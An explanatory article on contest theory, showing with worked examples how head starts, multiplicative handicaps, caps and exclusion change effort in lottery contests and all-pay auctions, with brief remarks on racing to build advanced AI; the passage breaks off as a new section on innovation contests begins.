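# Head starts and handicaps in contests, and what they imply for AI races

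## What are head starts and handicaps, and how is a contest modelled?

A contest is a competition in which no participant can recover its effort, whether or not it wins. A firm that spends two years on a drug and loses the patent race does not get those years back, and the same is true of the effort made by a losing litigant or a defeated army. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists marketing, job promotions, elections, research and development, war and sport as examples. Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies how much effort rivals make in contests and how the rules affect that effort.

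Much of the theory assumes a contest designer, someone outside the competition who sets its rules in advance and can commit to them. A designer who faces unequal contestants has two tools. A head start is a fixed bonus added to a contestant's score without any effort on its part. A handicap is a multiplicative weight that makes each unit of a contestant's effort count for less than a rival's. The usual advice to a designer who wants more effort is levelling, which means using these tools to bring the contestants' chances closer together. The theory also bears on the opposite proposal for the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which is to widen the leader's advantage on purpose so that the laggard stops trying to catch up and the leader can take more care.

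### Effort, prize and score

In the standard model, each contestant values the prize at v, and its expected payoff is its chance of winning times v, minus its spending. Effort is measured in units of whatever helps to win (in a technology race, research progress), and spending is what those units cost. In the simplest version, each unit costs 1, so effort and spending are equal.

Contestants can be unequal because one of them wants the prize more or because one of them works more cheaply. For predicting effort, it makes no difference which. Take a contestant with a prize worth 2 and a cost of 2 per unit. Its payoff at every level of effort is exactly double that of a contestant with a prize worth 1 and a cost of 1, so the same effort is best for both. A "weaker" contestant with v = 1 can therefore stand for a laggard that wants the prize as badly as the leader does but pays twice as much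 for each unit of progress. (That laggard's spending would be double its effort.)

The rule that turns efforts into chances of winning goes by the name of contest success function. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, write it in two steps, and the first step has room for both tools:

score = (weight × effort) + head start

There is no favouritism when every contestant has a weight of 1 and a head start of 0. Lowering one contestant's weight handicaps that contestant. If nobody has a head start, only the ratio of the weights matters, so halving the stronger contestant's weight has the same effect as doubling the weaker one's.

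Head starts and weights have different effects when a contestant makes no effort. A weight multiplies effort, so it adds nothing when effort is zero, whereas a head start still counts in full. A contestant can therefore use a head start in place of its own effort. This is one reason why, as Franke and colleagues show, the better tool for raising effort depends on how the contest picks its winner.

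### Two ways of picking a winner

In an all-pay auction, the contestant with the highest score always wins, and a fair draw usually breaks ties. The name comes from auctions in which losers also pay their bids. In a lottery contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total score, so a score of 3 against a rival's 1 gives a three-in-four chance of winning.

These models differ in decisiveness, meaning how surely a small advantage in score decides who wins. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a family of contests that connects them. Each contestant's effort is raised to a power r, and their chance of winning is their share of the resulting total. As Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) explain in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, a survey of the field, effort is irrelevant at r = 0, r = 1 gives the lottery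 contest, and an infinite r gives the all-pay auction. With two contestants, all-pay behaviour already appears once r reaches 2. The survey's examples of differing decisiveness are cricket and tennis, where a longer match format leaves less to luck.

Franke and colleagues analyse both models because which one suits a given competition is an empirical question. A third common model, the tournament, adds random noise to each contestant's effort and gives the prize to the contestant with the best result.

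### What two contestants do without favouritism

Suppose two contestants each know both values, v₁ and v₂, and v₁ is at least as large as v₂. They choose their efforts, x₁ and x₂, at the same time.

In the lottery contest the stronger one maximises v₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. It keeps adding effort until the last unit raises its expected prize by exactly what the unit costs, which happens when v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. The weaker one stops when v₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Both conditions hold together only if x₁/x₂ = v₁/v₂, so the efforts stand in the same ratio as the values. Substituting back gives the total effort, the sum of both contestants' expected efforts:

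total effort in the lottery contest = v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

When v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1, the stronger contestant's effort is 0.444 and the weaker one's is 0.222, for a total of 0.667.

The all-pay auction has no such resting point. Suppose the stronger contestant always chose an effort of 0.6. The weaker one would choose 0.61 and win. The stronger would then prefer 0.62, and both would keep raising their efforts until they got close to 1, where winning is no longer worth the effort to the weaker contestant and it drops to zero. But against a rival at zero, the stronger contestant wants to exert almost no effort, so the weaker one has a reason to compete again. A rival can always respond to a predictable effort by slightly exceeding it or by making no effort at all. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, like a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper, and in equilibrium both choose their efforts at random.

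A contestant will only randomise among efforts that are equally good for it, and the odds in those choices follow from this requirement. The weaker contestant never goes above v₂, the prize's value to it, so the stronger one never needs to either. In equilibrium, the stronger contestant draws its effort uniformly from between 0 and v₂. The weaker one makes no effort with probability 1 − v₂/v₁, and otherwise draws from the same range.

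With the values 2 and 1, the weaker contestant stays out half the time. If it enters with effort x, it wins a prize worth 1 with probability x, so its expected payoff after subtracting the effort is zero whatever x it picks. If the stronger contestant makes an effort of x, it wins with probability ½ + x/2. The prize is worth 2 to it, so it expects to win 1 + x, and subtracting the effort leaves 1 for every x in the range. Neither contestant can therefore do better by changing its mixture.

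The stronger contestant's average effort is v₂/2 and the weaker one's is v₂²/(2v₁), so:

total effort in the all-pay auction = v₂/2 + v₂²/(2v₁)

In the example, that comes to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. In *The all-pay-auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out the full set of equilibria for any number of contestants. They note that economists use this game to model research races, lobbying and promotions.

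| v₁ = 2, v₂ = 1, no favouritism | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger contestant's expected effort | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| Weaker contestant's expected effort | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| Total effort | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| Stronger contestant's chance of winning | 67% | 75% |
| Stronger contestant's expected payoff | 0.889 | 1 |
| Weaker contestant's expected payoff | 0.111 | 0 |

The lottery contest draws out more total effort than the all-pay auction when the stronger contestant's value is more than about 2.4 times the weaker one's. With v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1, for example, total effort is 0.75 in the lottery contest and 0.667 in the all-pay auction. When the values are this unequal, a very decisive contest is so one-sided that some luck in the outcome helps to keep the weaker contestant interested.

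In both models, contestants make less effort against an unequal rival than against an equal one. Against an equal, a contestant with v = 2 would make an effort of 0.5 in the lottery contest and 1 on average in the all-pay auction, and a contestant with v = 1 would make 0.25 and 0.5. When they face each other, both cut their effort, by a ninth in the lottery contest and by half in the all-pay auction. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker contestant sees little chance of winning and eases off, so the stronger can ease off too. Making rivals less equal can still raise total effort if it increases the value one of them places on the prize. If two contestants both have v = 1 and one of them rises to 2, total effort falls from 1 to 0.75 in the all-pay auction, but it rises from 0.5 to 0.667 in the lottery contest, because the larger prize value outweighs the discouragement.

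### Hand in cap

The word "handicap" began as the name of a bartering game. Two people each offered an item to swap, and an umpire named the sum that would make up the difference in value. The players put money into a pot, placed their hands in a cap, and drew them out together to signal whether they accepted. If both accepted or both refused, the umpire took the pot. If they disagreed, it went to the one who had accepted. As Yun (2011) notes in *History Of Handicapping, Part I*, the arrangement was clever because a lopsided valuation would split the traders and leave the umpire with nothing. This gave the umpire, who played the role of designer, a cash incentive to make the trade even.

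Handicapping is older than its name. According to the Wordorigins entry *handicap* (2020), an umpire settles the swap of a cloak for a hood in William Langland's poem *Piers Plowman*, from around 1390, and the game had the name by 1653. The same entry rejects the popular story that the word comes from beggars holding out their caps. Horse racing adopted the word when an umpire began to decide how much weight each horse should carry, to even up the chances of good and bad horses. Yun dates this to the 1850s, which is a century too late, since a *Sporting Kalendar* of 1751 prints the rules for a "Handy-Cap Match". Golfers adopted the word in the 1870s, though they had been giving each other strokes since at least the 1680s.

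Golf also shows how loosely the word "handicap" is used. One of the standard odds in early golf was "half-one", a free stroke at every second hole. That makes nine strokes over eighteen holes however well anyone plays, and a fixed allowance like this is a head start in the score formula. Extra weight on a fast horse is closer to a handicap proper, because it makes the same exertion yield less speed. Economists' usage is also inconsistent. Chowdhury and colleagues remark that "handicap" sounds negative and "head start" positive but that the two are the same for modelling purposes, and then separate additive from multiplicative favouritism because the incentives differ.

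### Favouritism in admissions and procurement

From 1998, the University of Michigan gave some applicants for undergraduate admission a clear head start. It scored applicants on an index of up to 150 points and automatically admitted those with more than 100. According to O'Connor (2003), in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, every applicant from an underrepresented minority received 20 points, as did recruited athletes and applicants from disadvantaged schools, while an outstanding essay earned at most 3. Nothing an applicant did could raise or lower the 20 points. The US Supreme Court struck the scheme down by six votes to three in 2003 because these automatic points replaced individual judgement of each applicant.

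Bid preferences in public procurement are a nearly multiplicative example. *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions* (Krasnokutskaya and Seim, 2011) studies road contracts in California, where the lowest bid wins. When ranking the bids, the state reduces each small firm's bid by 5% of the lowest bid from a non-favoured firm, but it pays a small firm that wins its full bid. Between 2002 and 2005, the preference changed the winner in 5% of projects.

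Once the lowest bid passes $1 million, the percentage preference works as a fixed bonus because it is capped at $50,000. The California State Assembly's 2018 explanatory sheet, *How a Bid Preference Works*, gives the example of a large firm that bids $5 million against a small firm's $5.1 million. Five per cent would be $250,000, but the cap limits the preference to $50,000, so the small firm still loses. These auctions illustrate the tools but not the full model, since a losing bidder loses only what it spent preparing its bid.

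### Designers who want less effort

Michigan and California were trying to change who wins, but the theory mostly concerns designers who want as much total effort as possible. For them, the discouragement effect is a problem to fix. Chowdhury and colleagues note that this aim does not suit every contest. Effort can go into corruption or be wasted. In an election, the designer might prefer the candidates to spend less, and a war usually has no designer.

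A designer who wants contestants to put in less effort can try to exploit the discouragement effect. This means using the same tools in reverse, giving the head start to the stronger contestant or the handicap to the weaker one, and hoping that the weaker one gives up and the stronger one relaxes. The approach might suit a race to build advanced AI if hurried work adds to a shared risk, meaning the chance of a disaster that harms every contestant, whoever causes it. In the all-pay example, the weaker contestant already stays out half the time. The designer would look for rules that keep it out more often without giving the stronger contestant a new reason to try harder.

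## Does making rivals more equal always raise total effort?

The argument for levelling is that giving one contestant an advantage can make both try less. Suppose two equal contestants in a lottery contest each value the prize at 1, and each makes an effort of 0.25. Now suppose one contestant's effort counts double. If neither changed their effort, the stronger contestant would win two times in three. An extra 0.01 of effort would raise the weaker one's chance of winning by only about 0.009, which is worth less than the extra effort, so the weaker one cuts back. The stronger one cuts back too because, as *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* explains, it can get the same chance of winning with less effort. Each ends up making an effort of 0.222, and total effort falls from 0.5 to 0.444. A designer who removes the advantage brings total effort back to 0.5.

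The same thing seems to happen when contestants differ in how much they value the prize. The table compares the unequal pair from the earlier example with an equal pair with the same average value.

| Prize values | Efforts, lottery contest | Total | Expected efforts, all-pay auction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.444 and 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 |

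Levelling doubles total effort in the all-pay auction, where both contestants work harder. In the lottery contest, it raises total effort by only an eighth. The formerly stronger contestant works less, because the prize is now worth less to it, but the weaker one increases its effort by more than the stronger one reduces its own. The usual explanation, that inequality makes both sides ease off, therefore does not quite fit the lottery contest.

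### Barring the strongest contestant

When a contest has three or more contestants, the designer can also level it more crudely, by excluding the strongest. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, studied lobbying as an all-pay auction, with a politician as the designer and the lobbyists' payments as the effort. They found that a politician who wants the largest total payment may do best to exclude the lobbyists who value the prize most. Economists call this the exclusion principle.

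Suppose three contestants value a prize at 4, 1 and 1. If all three may compete, there is an equilibrium in which one of the weaker contestants always stays out and the other stays out three-quarters of the time. The formula for two contestants then gives a total effort of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. (There are also equilibria in which both weaker contestants sometimes compete. If they behave alike, total effort is slightly lower, at 0.608.) If the designer bars the strongest contestant, the other two are equally matched, and their total effort rises to 1 on average, the full value of the prize to either of them.

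Excluding the strongest contestant raises total effort only if the remaining contestants are well matched. If three contestants value the prize at 4, 1 and 0.5, excluding the strongest would cut total effort from 0.625 to 0.375. The third contestant's value would have to be above about 0.72 for exclusion to raise total effort.

Barring the strongest contestant also raises total effort only if the designer must give the prize to the highest bidder. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, let the designer announce that the strongest contestant wins only if it beats its best rival by a set margin, which amounts to giving the rivals a head start. If the strongest contestant values the prize at 4, its best rival values it at 1, and the margin is just under 3, the strongest contestant adds the whole margin to the effort it would have made anyway. Total effort comes close to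 3.625, far more than exclusion can produce. A designer who can use this rule should never bar the strongest contestant, though barring the second strongest may sometimes raise total effort.

Fang (2002) showed in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* that excluding a contestant from a lottery contest does not raise total effort, even without such a rule. A contestant with prize value v adds effort until its share of total effort X is 1 − X/v, or makes no effort if that is negative. The shares must add up to 1. If the designer bars someone who was making an effort, the remaining shares add up to less than 1 at the old X, so X must fall to bring them back to 1. With values of 4, 1 and 1, total effort is 0.889 when everyone competes and 0.5 without the strongest contestant. Luck already keeps the weaker contestants competing, so removing their rival does not encourage them enough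 to replace its effort.

Fang found the same contrast for a cap on effort, another common way to level a contest. In an all-pay auction where the contestants value the prize at 2 and 1, a cap just under 0.5 leads both to exert the maximum effort allowed, and total effort rises from 0.75 to nearly 1. In a lottery contest, a cap cannot raise total effort.

### Relative and absolute differences

The broadest challenge to the levelling argument is Drugov and Ryvkin's *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (2020; journal version 2025). They argue that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical basis in single-round contests. Whether inequality lowers total effort depends on the kind of inequality and on how the modeller adds it.

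Contest models differ in how two equal contestants respond when both improve by the same amount. If their efforts stay the same, the model has relative differences, meaning that only the comparison between the contestants matters. If their efforts change, the model has absolute differences.

The example that opened this section has relative differences, so nothing changes if every unit of both contestants' effort counts double. Inequality lowers total effort in this model because both contestants reduce their effort, by the same amount. But Drugov and Ryvkin point out that this model and a mathematically equivalent tournament are the only widely used ones that fit the usual story exactly. In most models, one contestant's effort rises and the other's falls, at least when the inequality is small, and total effort can rise or fall.

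In one tournament model, where the cost of effort grows with its square, total effort rises as the contestants become less equal. The stronger contestant's advantage multiplies the effect of its own effort by t and divides the effect of its rival's effort by t. As long as luck matters enough to keep the weaker contestant in the contest, their efforts are proportional to t and 1/t. Total effort is then proportional to t + 1/t, which is 2 when the contestants are equal (t = 1) and 2.05 when t = 1.25. The total rises because the stronger contestant adds more effort than the weaker one cuts.

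Changes in prize values or unit costs can change total effort without making contestants more or less equal. In a lottery contest between two equal contestants, for example, raising the value each places on the prize from 1 to 2 doubles total effort. To isolate the effect of inequality, a comparison therefore has to hold some average of these values or costs constant, and the answer depends on which average.

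Levelling the pair with values 2 and 1 at their average value of 1.5 raised total effort from 0.667 to 0.75. But these contestants behave exactly like two who both value the prize at 1 and have unit effort costs of 0.5 and 1. Two equal contestants with the average unit cost of 0.75 produce a total effort of 0.667, the same as the unequal pair. So equalising values at their average raises total effort, but equalising costs at their average leaves it unchanged.

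In this model, total effort is always half the harmonic mean of the two values (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). The harmonic mean of 2 and 1 is 1.333, so giving both rivals the same value raises total effort if that value is above 1.333 and reduces it if it is below. At 1.25 each, for example, total effort would be 0.625, down from 0.667. Drugov and Ryvkin show that something similar holds for absolute differences in general. In each model, a particular average determines total effort, and when that average belongs to the usual family of means, one way of increasing inequality always lowers total effort and another always raises it.

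Their results do not cover the all-pay auction, where the discouragement effect is much stronger. They also do not conclude that designers should give up on levelling. Real contestants might lose heart for psychological reasons not included in these models (laboratory results are mixed), and a designer may want a balanced contest for reasons other than effort.

### Costs that rise with effort

So far, every unit of effort in the lottery contest has had the same cost. In many contests, later units cost more because people get tired or the easy improvements run out. Suppose effort e costs c × e², and the prize is worth 1. If c is 1 for both contestants, total effort is 0.707. If c is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other, which keeps the average at 1, their efforts are 0.482 and 0.278, and the total rises to 0.760. With a constant cost per unit, making the costs unequal while keeping their average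 the same would not have changed total effort.

Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, showed in a more general setting that greater variation in ability, around an unchanged average, raises total effort if costs are not too steep and lowers it if they are steep enough. Intuitively, if costs rise gently, the abler contestant can add enough effort to make up for what the less able one drops. But if costs rise sharply just above the abler contestant's usual effort, it can add very little, while the less able one still cuts back.

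Ryvkin's method assumes that the contestants have similar abilities. The gains and losses in effort then cancel out to a first approximation, so whether total effort rises or falls depends on a second, smaller term that involves the shape of the cost function. This approximation lets the result hold whether or not contestants know each other's abilities, but we can learn little from it about contests between very unequal rivals.

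### Uncertain skill

These examples also assume that contestants know how strong they are. *Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) studies contests where they do not, such as a promotion contest between two recent recruits. Each contestant knows the range of skill that it and its rival might have, but not the exact level of either. Skill and effort together determine output, and the contestant with the higher output wins.

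Both contestants then choose the same effort in equilibrium, even if everyone expects one to be much more skilled. A little extra effort changes the result only when the two would otherwise have tied, and both face the same chance of a tie. How hard they work depends on how likely a tie is and how productive extra effort is at the skill levels where ties occur.

Greater inequality can increase that incentive. Let output be skill times effort, with a prize worth 1 and a cost of e⁴/4, where e is effort. One contestant's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.5, and the other's anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5, so both have an expected skill of 2.5. Each makes an effort of 0.89. If the first range moves down to 0–4 and the second up to 2–4, the expected skills become 2 and 3, yet both efforts rise to 0.93. Ties are as likely as before, but they now occur at higher levels of skill, where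 extra effort adds more to output. If skill and effort were instead added together, and skills followed bell curves of equal width, moving the two curves apart would make ties rarer, and inequality would again reduce effort.

Bastani and colleagues also find that effort can rise when one contestant's skill becomes more uncertain. An employer who wants workers to compete hard for a promotion might therefore benefit from hiring someone with a short track record.

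### What the designer wants

Contest designers can have aims other than raising or lowering total effort, and Chowdhury and colleagues list several. The organiser of a research competition may care most about the winner's effort, while a recruiter may care most about whether the best candidate wins. An auctioneer might want the contestants to do well. A sports league often wants a close finish because spectators enjoy it.

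Levelling can help with one of these aims and hurt another. In the lottery contest with values of 2 and 1, setting both values to 1.5 raises total effort but lowers the highest individual effort from 0.444 to 0.375. That makes levelling the worse choice if only the best research result is useful. Seel and Wasser (2014), whose work Chowdhury and colleagues survey, found that moderate inequality is best for a designer who cares about a mixture of the highest and the average effort.

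A recruiter has a more direct reason to be cautious about leveling a contest. If head starts or handicaps completely level a contest between two candidates, the better one wins only half the time. Some unequal treatment can even help to find the best contestant when the designer cannot observe ability. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2016) studied an all-pay auction in which only the contestants know their own abilities. They found that, for some distributions of ability, the designer picks better by making the prize depend on who wins it, even if the contestants look alike at the start.

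### When levelling is safe

For a designer who wants more total effort, levelling is safest in a single all-pay auction between two contestants who know each other's values. Total effort between unequal contestants is always below the lower of the two values, whereas equal contestants produce a total equal to their common value. Giving both contestants the same value, anywhere from the lower original value to the higher one, therefore raises total effort, even if it means lowering the stronger contestant's value to match the weaker one's.

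In a lottery contest, the same change lowers total effort. When each unit of effort has a constant cost, the designer of a lottery contest can change how much each contestant's effort counts, up to the point where their chances are equal, without lowering total effort, because this affects only the relative difference between them. Raising the weaker contestant's prize value or lowering its costs always increases total effort, as long as it does not overtake its rival. Lowering the stronger contestant's value or raising its costs always reduces total effort, so a designer who makes both changes to equalize the contestants raises total effort only if their common value is above the harmonic mean of their original values. No such simple rule holds with steeply rising costs, uncertain skill or a third contestant, and the designer has to work out the effect for the particular contest.

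## How does a head start work when the highest score always wins?

In an all-pay auction, a head start for the weaker contestant can more than double total effort without changing either side's chance of winning. In the running example, the stronger contestant values the prize at 2 and the weaker one at 1. Without favouritism, the stronger contestant never exerts an effort above 1 and has an expected payoff of 1. If the weaker contestant gets a head start of 1, the stronger one needs an effort of 1 just to tie with a rival that makes no effort, and it is willing to go as high as 2.

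*Contests with endogenous discrimination* (Li and Yu, 2012) showed that when two contestants each know how much the other values winning, the head start for the weaker one that produces the most effort is the difference between their values, v₁ − v₂. In equilibrium, the stronger contestant chooses its effort uniformly at random between v₁ − v₂ and v₁. The weaker one makes no effort with probability (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, and otherwise chooses uniformly at random between 0 and v₂.

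In the example, the stronger contestant's effort is somewhere between 1 and 2. If it chooses x, it wins with probability x/2, so it expects a prize worth x and its payoff is zero whatever it picks. The weaker contestant makes no effort half the time. If it chooses an effort of y, its score is 1 + y, which beats the stronger one's with probability y, so its payoff is also zero. Neither can do better by changing its mixture. The average efforts are 1.5 and 0.25, and in general:

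total effort with the best head start = v₁ − v₂/2 + v₂²/(2v₁)

That comes to 1.75 in the example, up from 0.75. The weaker contestant behaves as it did without the head start. The stronger one adds the whole head start to its usual effort, so it still wins three times in four and the contest is no more level than before.

### Where the extra effort comes from

The contestants either keep the prize's value as payoff or use it up as effort, so total effort equals the prize's expected value to the winner minus both payoffs. In the example, the stronger contestant wins three-quarters of the time, so the expected value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. Without a head start, the stronger contestant keeps 1 of this and the other 0.75 becomes effort. With the best head start, neither contestant keeps any of it, so all 1.75 becomes effort.

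A head start below v₁ − v₂ turns part of the stronger contestant's surplus into effort, one unit for each unit of head start. With a larger head start, the weaker contestant also has a surplus, and the stronger one sometimes gives up. For example, the stronger contestant will not go above a score of 2, so a rival with a head start of 1.5 can be sure of winning with an effort of 0.5.

| Head start for the weaker contestant (v₁ = 2, v₂ = 1) | Total effort | Stronger one's payoff | Weaker one's payoff | Stronger one's chance of winning |
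|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 1.25 | 1.36 | 0 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

A head start that is too large reduces effort more than one that is too small by the same amount. If it is 0.25 too small, effort falls by 0.25, but if it is 0.25 too large, effort falls by 0.39. A designer who is unsure of the contestants' values should therefore lean toward a smaller head start.

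Franke and colleagues prove that no head start alone can raise total effort to 2, the most the prize is worth to anyone. Even with the best head start, total effort falls short because the weaker contestant sometimes wins. Total effort could reach 2 only if the stronger contestant always made an effort of 2 and always won. To keep the weaker contestant from outbidding the stronger one, the head start could be at most 1. But then the stronger contestant could win just as surely with an effort slightly above 1, so it would have no reason to make an effort of 2.

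### Choosing who gets the head start

With three or more contestants, the designer also has to choose whom to favour. Large head starts can exclude contestants, because a contestant will stay out if a rival's head start exceeds its own by more than the prize is worth to it. One approach is to exclude everyone except the strongest contestant and one opponent, then give that opponent Li and Yu's head start over the strongest.

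Total effort is highest when the strongest contestant faces either the second strongest or the weakest. If the opponent values the prize at v, total effort falls short of the strongest contestant's value, v₁, by v(v₁ − v)/(2v₁). This shortfall is largest when v is half of v₁, so the designer wants an opponent whose value is as far from that midpoint as possible. A strong opponent exerts a lot of effort itself, while a weak one exerts little but can be given a larger head start, which forces more effort from the strongest contestant. Franke and colleagues show that the second strongest is the better choice when v₁ is less than v₂ + vₙ, the sum of the second strongest and weakest contestants' values, and the weakest is better when v₁ is greater.

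Suppose three contestants value the prize at 4, 3 and 1.5. Favouring the second strongest gives a total effort of 3.625, and favouring the weakest gives 3.53. If the weakest contestant valued the prize at 0.5 instead, favouring that contestant would give 3.78, so the designer should then favour the weakest.

When v₁ is less than v₂ + vₙ, the designer can do slightly better still by keeping three contestants active. With values of 4, 3 and 1.5, let the second strongest keep its head start of 1 and give the weakest 1.75. There is then an equilibrium with these efforts:

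| Values 4, 3 and 1.5 | Only the two strongest active | All three active |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest contestant's expected effort | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Second strongest's expected effort | 1.125 | 1 |
| Weakest contestant's expected effort | 0 | 0.016 |
| Total effort | 3.625 | 3.641 |

The weakest contestant competes only one time in eight, but its head start means that the strongest can no longer win with an effort below 1.75. The second strongest also has to beat this score, so it more often makes no effort. In this example, the drop in its effort exactly cancels the rise in the strongest contestant's, so total effort increases only by the small amount the weakest contributes. The improvement is less than half a per cent, so it matters more for the theory than for a practical designer. It shows that looking only at pairs of contestants is not enough to find the best head starts.

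It is hard to work out who competes in such contests, and over what range of efforts. Siegel's *Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs* (2014) gives an algorithm for a broad class of them, including contests with several prizes. The algorithm constructs the only equilibrium in which no contestant uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Siegel also found that head starts and differences in value have substantially different strategic effects. In the running example, raising the weaker contestant's value by 1 would make the two equal, and each would win half the time, whereas a head start of 1 leaves their chances at 75% and 25%.

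But Siegel's algorithm does not settle the designer's problem. Franke and colleagues point out that in a contest for a single prize, it handles only cases with exactly two active contestants. It also excludes borderline cases such as Li and Yu's head start, under which the highest score worth reaching is exactly the same for both contestants. As of 2018, no one had yet fully described the equilibria of all-pay auctions with head starts.

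### When contestants keep their values private

Li and Yu's designer needs to know both values exactly. In *Favoritism in asymmetric contests*, Kirkegaard (2012) studied a designer who knows only how likely each value is. Each of the two contestants knows its own value but not its rival's, and everyone knows the range each value comes from. One contestant is weak, meaning that its value is more likely than its rival's to be near zero and cannot go as high.

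*Favoritism in Contests* (2008), an early draft of Kirkegaard's paper, includes an example in which the weak contestant's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the strong one's anywhere from 0 to 3. Without favouritism, the weak contestant's expected effort is 0.150 and the strong one's is 0.321. The best head start to give the weak contestant is about 1.07. The strong one then stays out whenever its value is below about 1.39, which happens 46% of the time, but it works much harder when it enters. Its expected effort rises to 0.701, while the weak contestant's falls to 0.048. Total effort rises from 0.471 to 0.749.

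When values are private, a head start therefore has costs that were absent from Li and Yu's case. The favoured contestant eases off, and the strong one sometimes does not take part. To show that a small head start is nevertheless worth it, Kirkegaard uses a method that the economist Roger Myerson developed for ordinary auctions in 1981. It assigns each contestant a number that measures how much total effort the designer gains when a contestant with that value wins:

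virtual value = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that the contestant's value is below v, and the density f(v) measures how likely values close to v are. The first term reflects that a contestant with value v is willing to work more for a better chance of winning. The second term is subtracted because a contestant that wins more often when its value is low has less to lose by holding back when its value is high. Myerson's result implies that total effort equals the expected virtual value of the winner, as long as a contestant with a value of zero gets a payoff of zero.

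In the example, a contestant with value v has a virtual value of 2v − 1 if weak and 2v − 3 if strong. When both contestants' values are close to zero, their virtual values are about −1 and −3, so a win for either reduces total effort, but a win for the strong contestant reduces it three times as much. A small head start changes the winner only in these cases, because it makes a strong contestant with a very low value drop out, and so total effort rises. The designer should keep increasing the head start until the strong contestant that is just about to drop out has the same virtual value as the average weak contestant it would have beaten. This happens at a head start of 1.07, where both virtual values are about −0.23.

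The argument holds for any pair of ranges in which values near zero are more likely for the weak contestant, whatever handicap is already in place. It shows only that some small head start helps. Finding the best size takes detailed knowledge of both ranges. A head start for the strong contestant is riskier, and it always lowers total effort if there is no handicap and the weak contestant's range is a scaled-down copy of the strong one's.

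Kirkegaard's 2009 draft, *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests*, notes that giving the weak contestant a head start is equivalent to charging the strong one a fixed fee to take part. In its three-contestant example, two strong contestants compete so hard that a weak third one stays out. A small head start does not bring the weak contestant in, but its rivals now have to beat its score, and total effort rises. A large enough head start makes the weak contestant compete, so favouritism increases its effort, the reverse of the usual response. Kirkegaard's *Preferential Treatment may Hurt* (2010) shows that some members of a diverse favoured group can end up worse off, because the others compete more aggressively.

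### Why handicapping the strong contestant can backfire

A moderate handicap on the stronger contestant always raises total effort when both values are known, but it may not when they are private, and virtual values show why. In the example with ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 3, the designer would like the weak contestant to win whenever the strong one's value is below 1, and the strong contestant to win whenever its value is above 2. In the contest itself, the weak contestant wins too rarely when values are low and too often when they are high. For example, the strong contestant wins if both have a value of 0.5, but the weak one wins if its value is 0.9 and the strong one's is 2.

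A handicap on the strong contestant helps its rival at every level, which corrects the first mistake but worsens the second. Clark and Riis showed in 2000 that the benefit outweighs the harm when all values in each range are equally likely. In the example, the best handicap makes each unit of the weak contestant's effort count about 3.6 times as much as the strong one's, and raises total effort from 0.471 to 0.672. A head start does better because it changes the outcome only when values are low.

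Kirkegaard also describes contests in which the designer should handicap the weak contestant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the weak contestant does not want the prize, and that otherwise its value comes from the same range as the strong one's. The strong contestant holds back because its effort is wasted if its rival isn't competing. A weak contestant that does want the prize knows it has a real opponent, so it works harder than a strong contestant with the same value and wins too often. The best rule counts the weak contestant's effort at half weight, which also ensures that the prize goes to whoever values it more. A handicap is still best in a similar example where the weak contestant's value is merely very likely to be low, but the best weight there is about 0.61.

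### Why designers combine the two

Once the weak contestant has a head start, it no longer needs a handicap on its rival to help it when values are low. The designer can then use the handicap to correct the other mistake, the weak contestant's excess of wins when values are high. How it should do so depends on how unequal the contestants are:

- If the strong contestant's values go up to 2 and the weak one's to 1, the weak contestant should have a moderate head start and the strong one a handicap.
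- If the strong contestant's values go up to 3, the weak one should have a larger head start and a handicap as well. In this case the handicap adds less than 0.002 to total effort.
- If they go up to 5, the weak contestant should have a head start of 2.5, and its own effort should count for nothing. The strong contestant makes an effort of 2.5 whenever its value is higher than that, which is half the time. Total effort is 1.25, more than the prize could ever be worth to the weak contestant.

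Kirkegaard found a real funding scheme that gave some contestants both a head start and a handicap. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council based 60% of an applicant's score on past research and 40% on the proposed project, which gave established researchers a head start. For new scholars, the council could reverse the weights if that gave a better score, so the same improvement to a proposal could add less to an established researcher's score than to a new scholar's. This arrangement could raise the quality of proposals if new scholars want the grants much more than established researchers do. Kirkegaard also found that favouritism can sometimes increase total effort and leave both contestants better off on average.

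### When only the best effort counts

The organiser of an innovation contest may plan to use only the best entry. Seel and Wasser (2014), in *On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions*, asked whether such an organiser should favour one of two contestants who look identical. Each contestant's value for winning is private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

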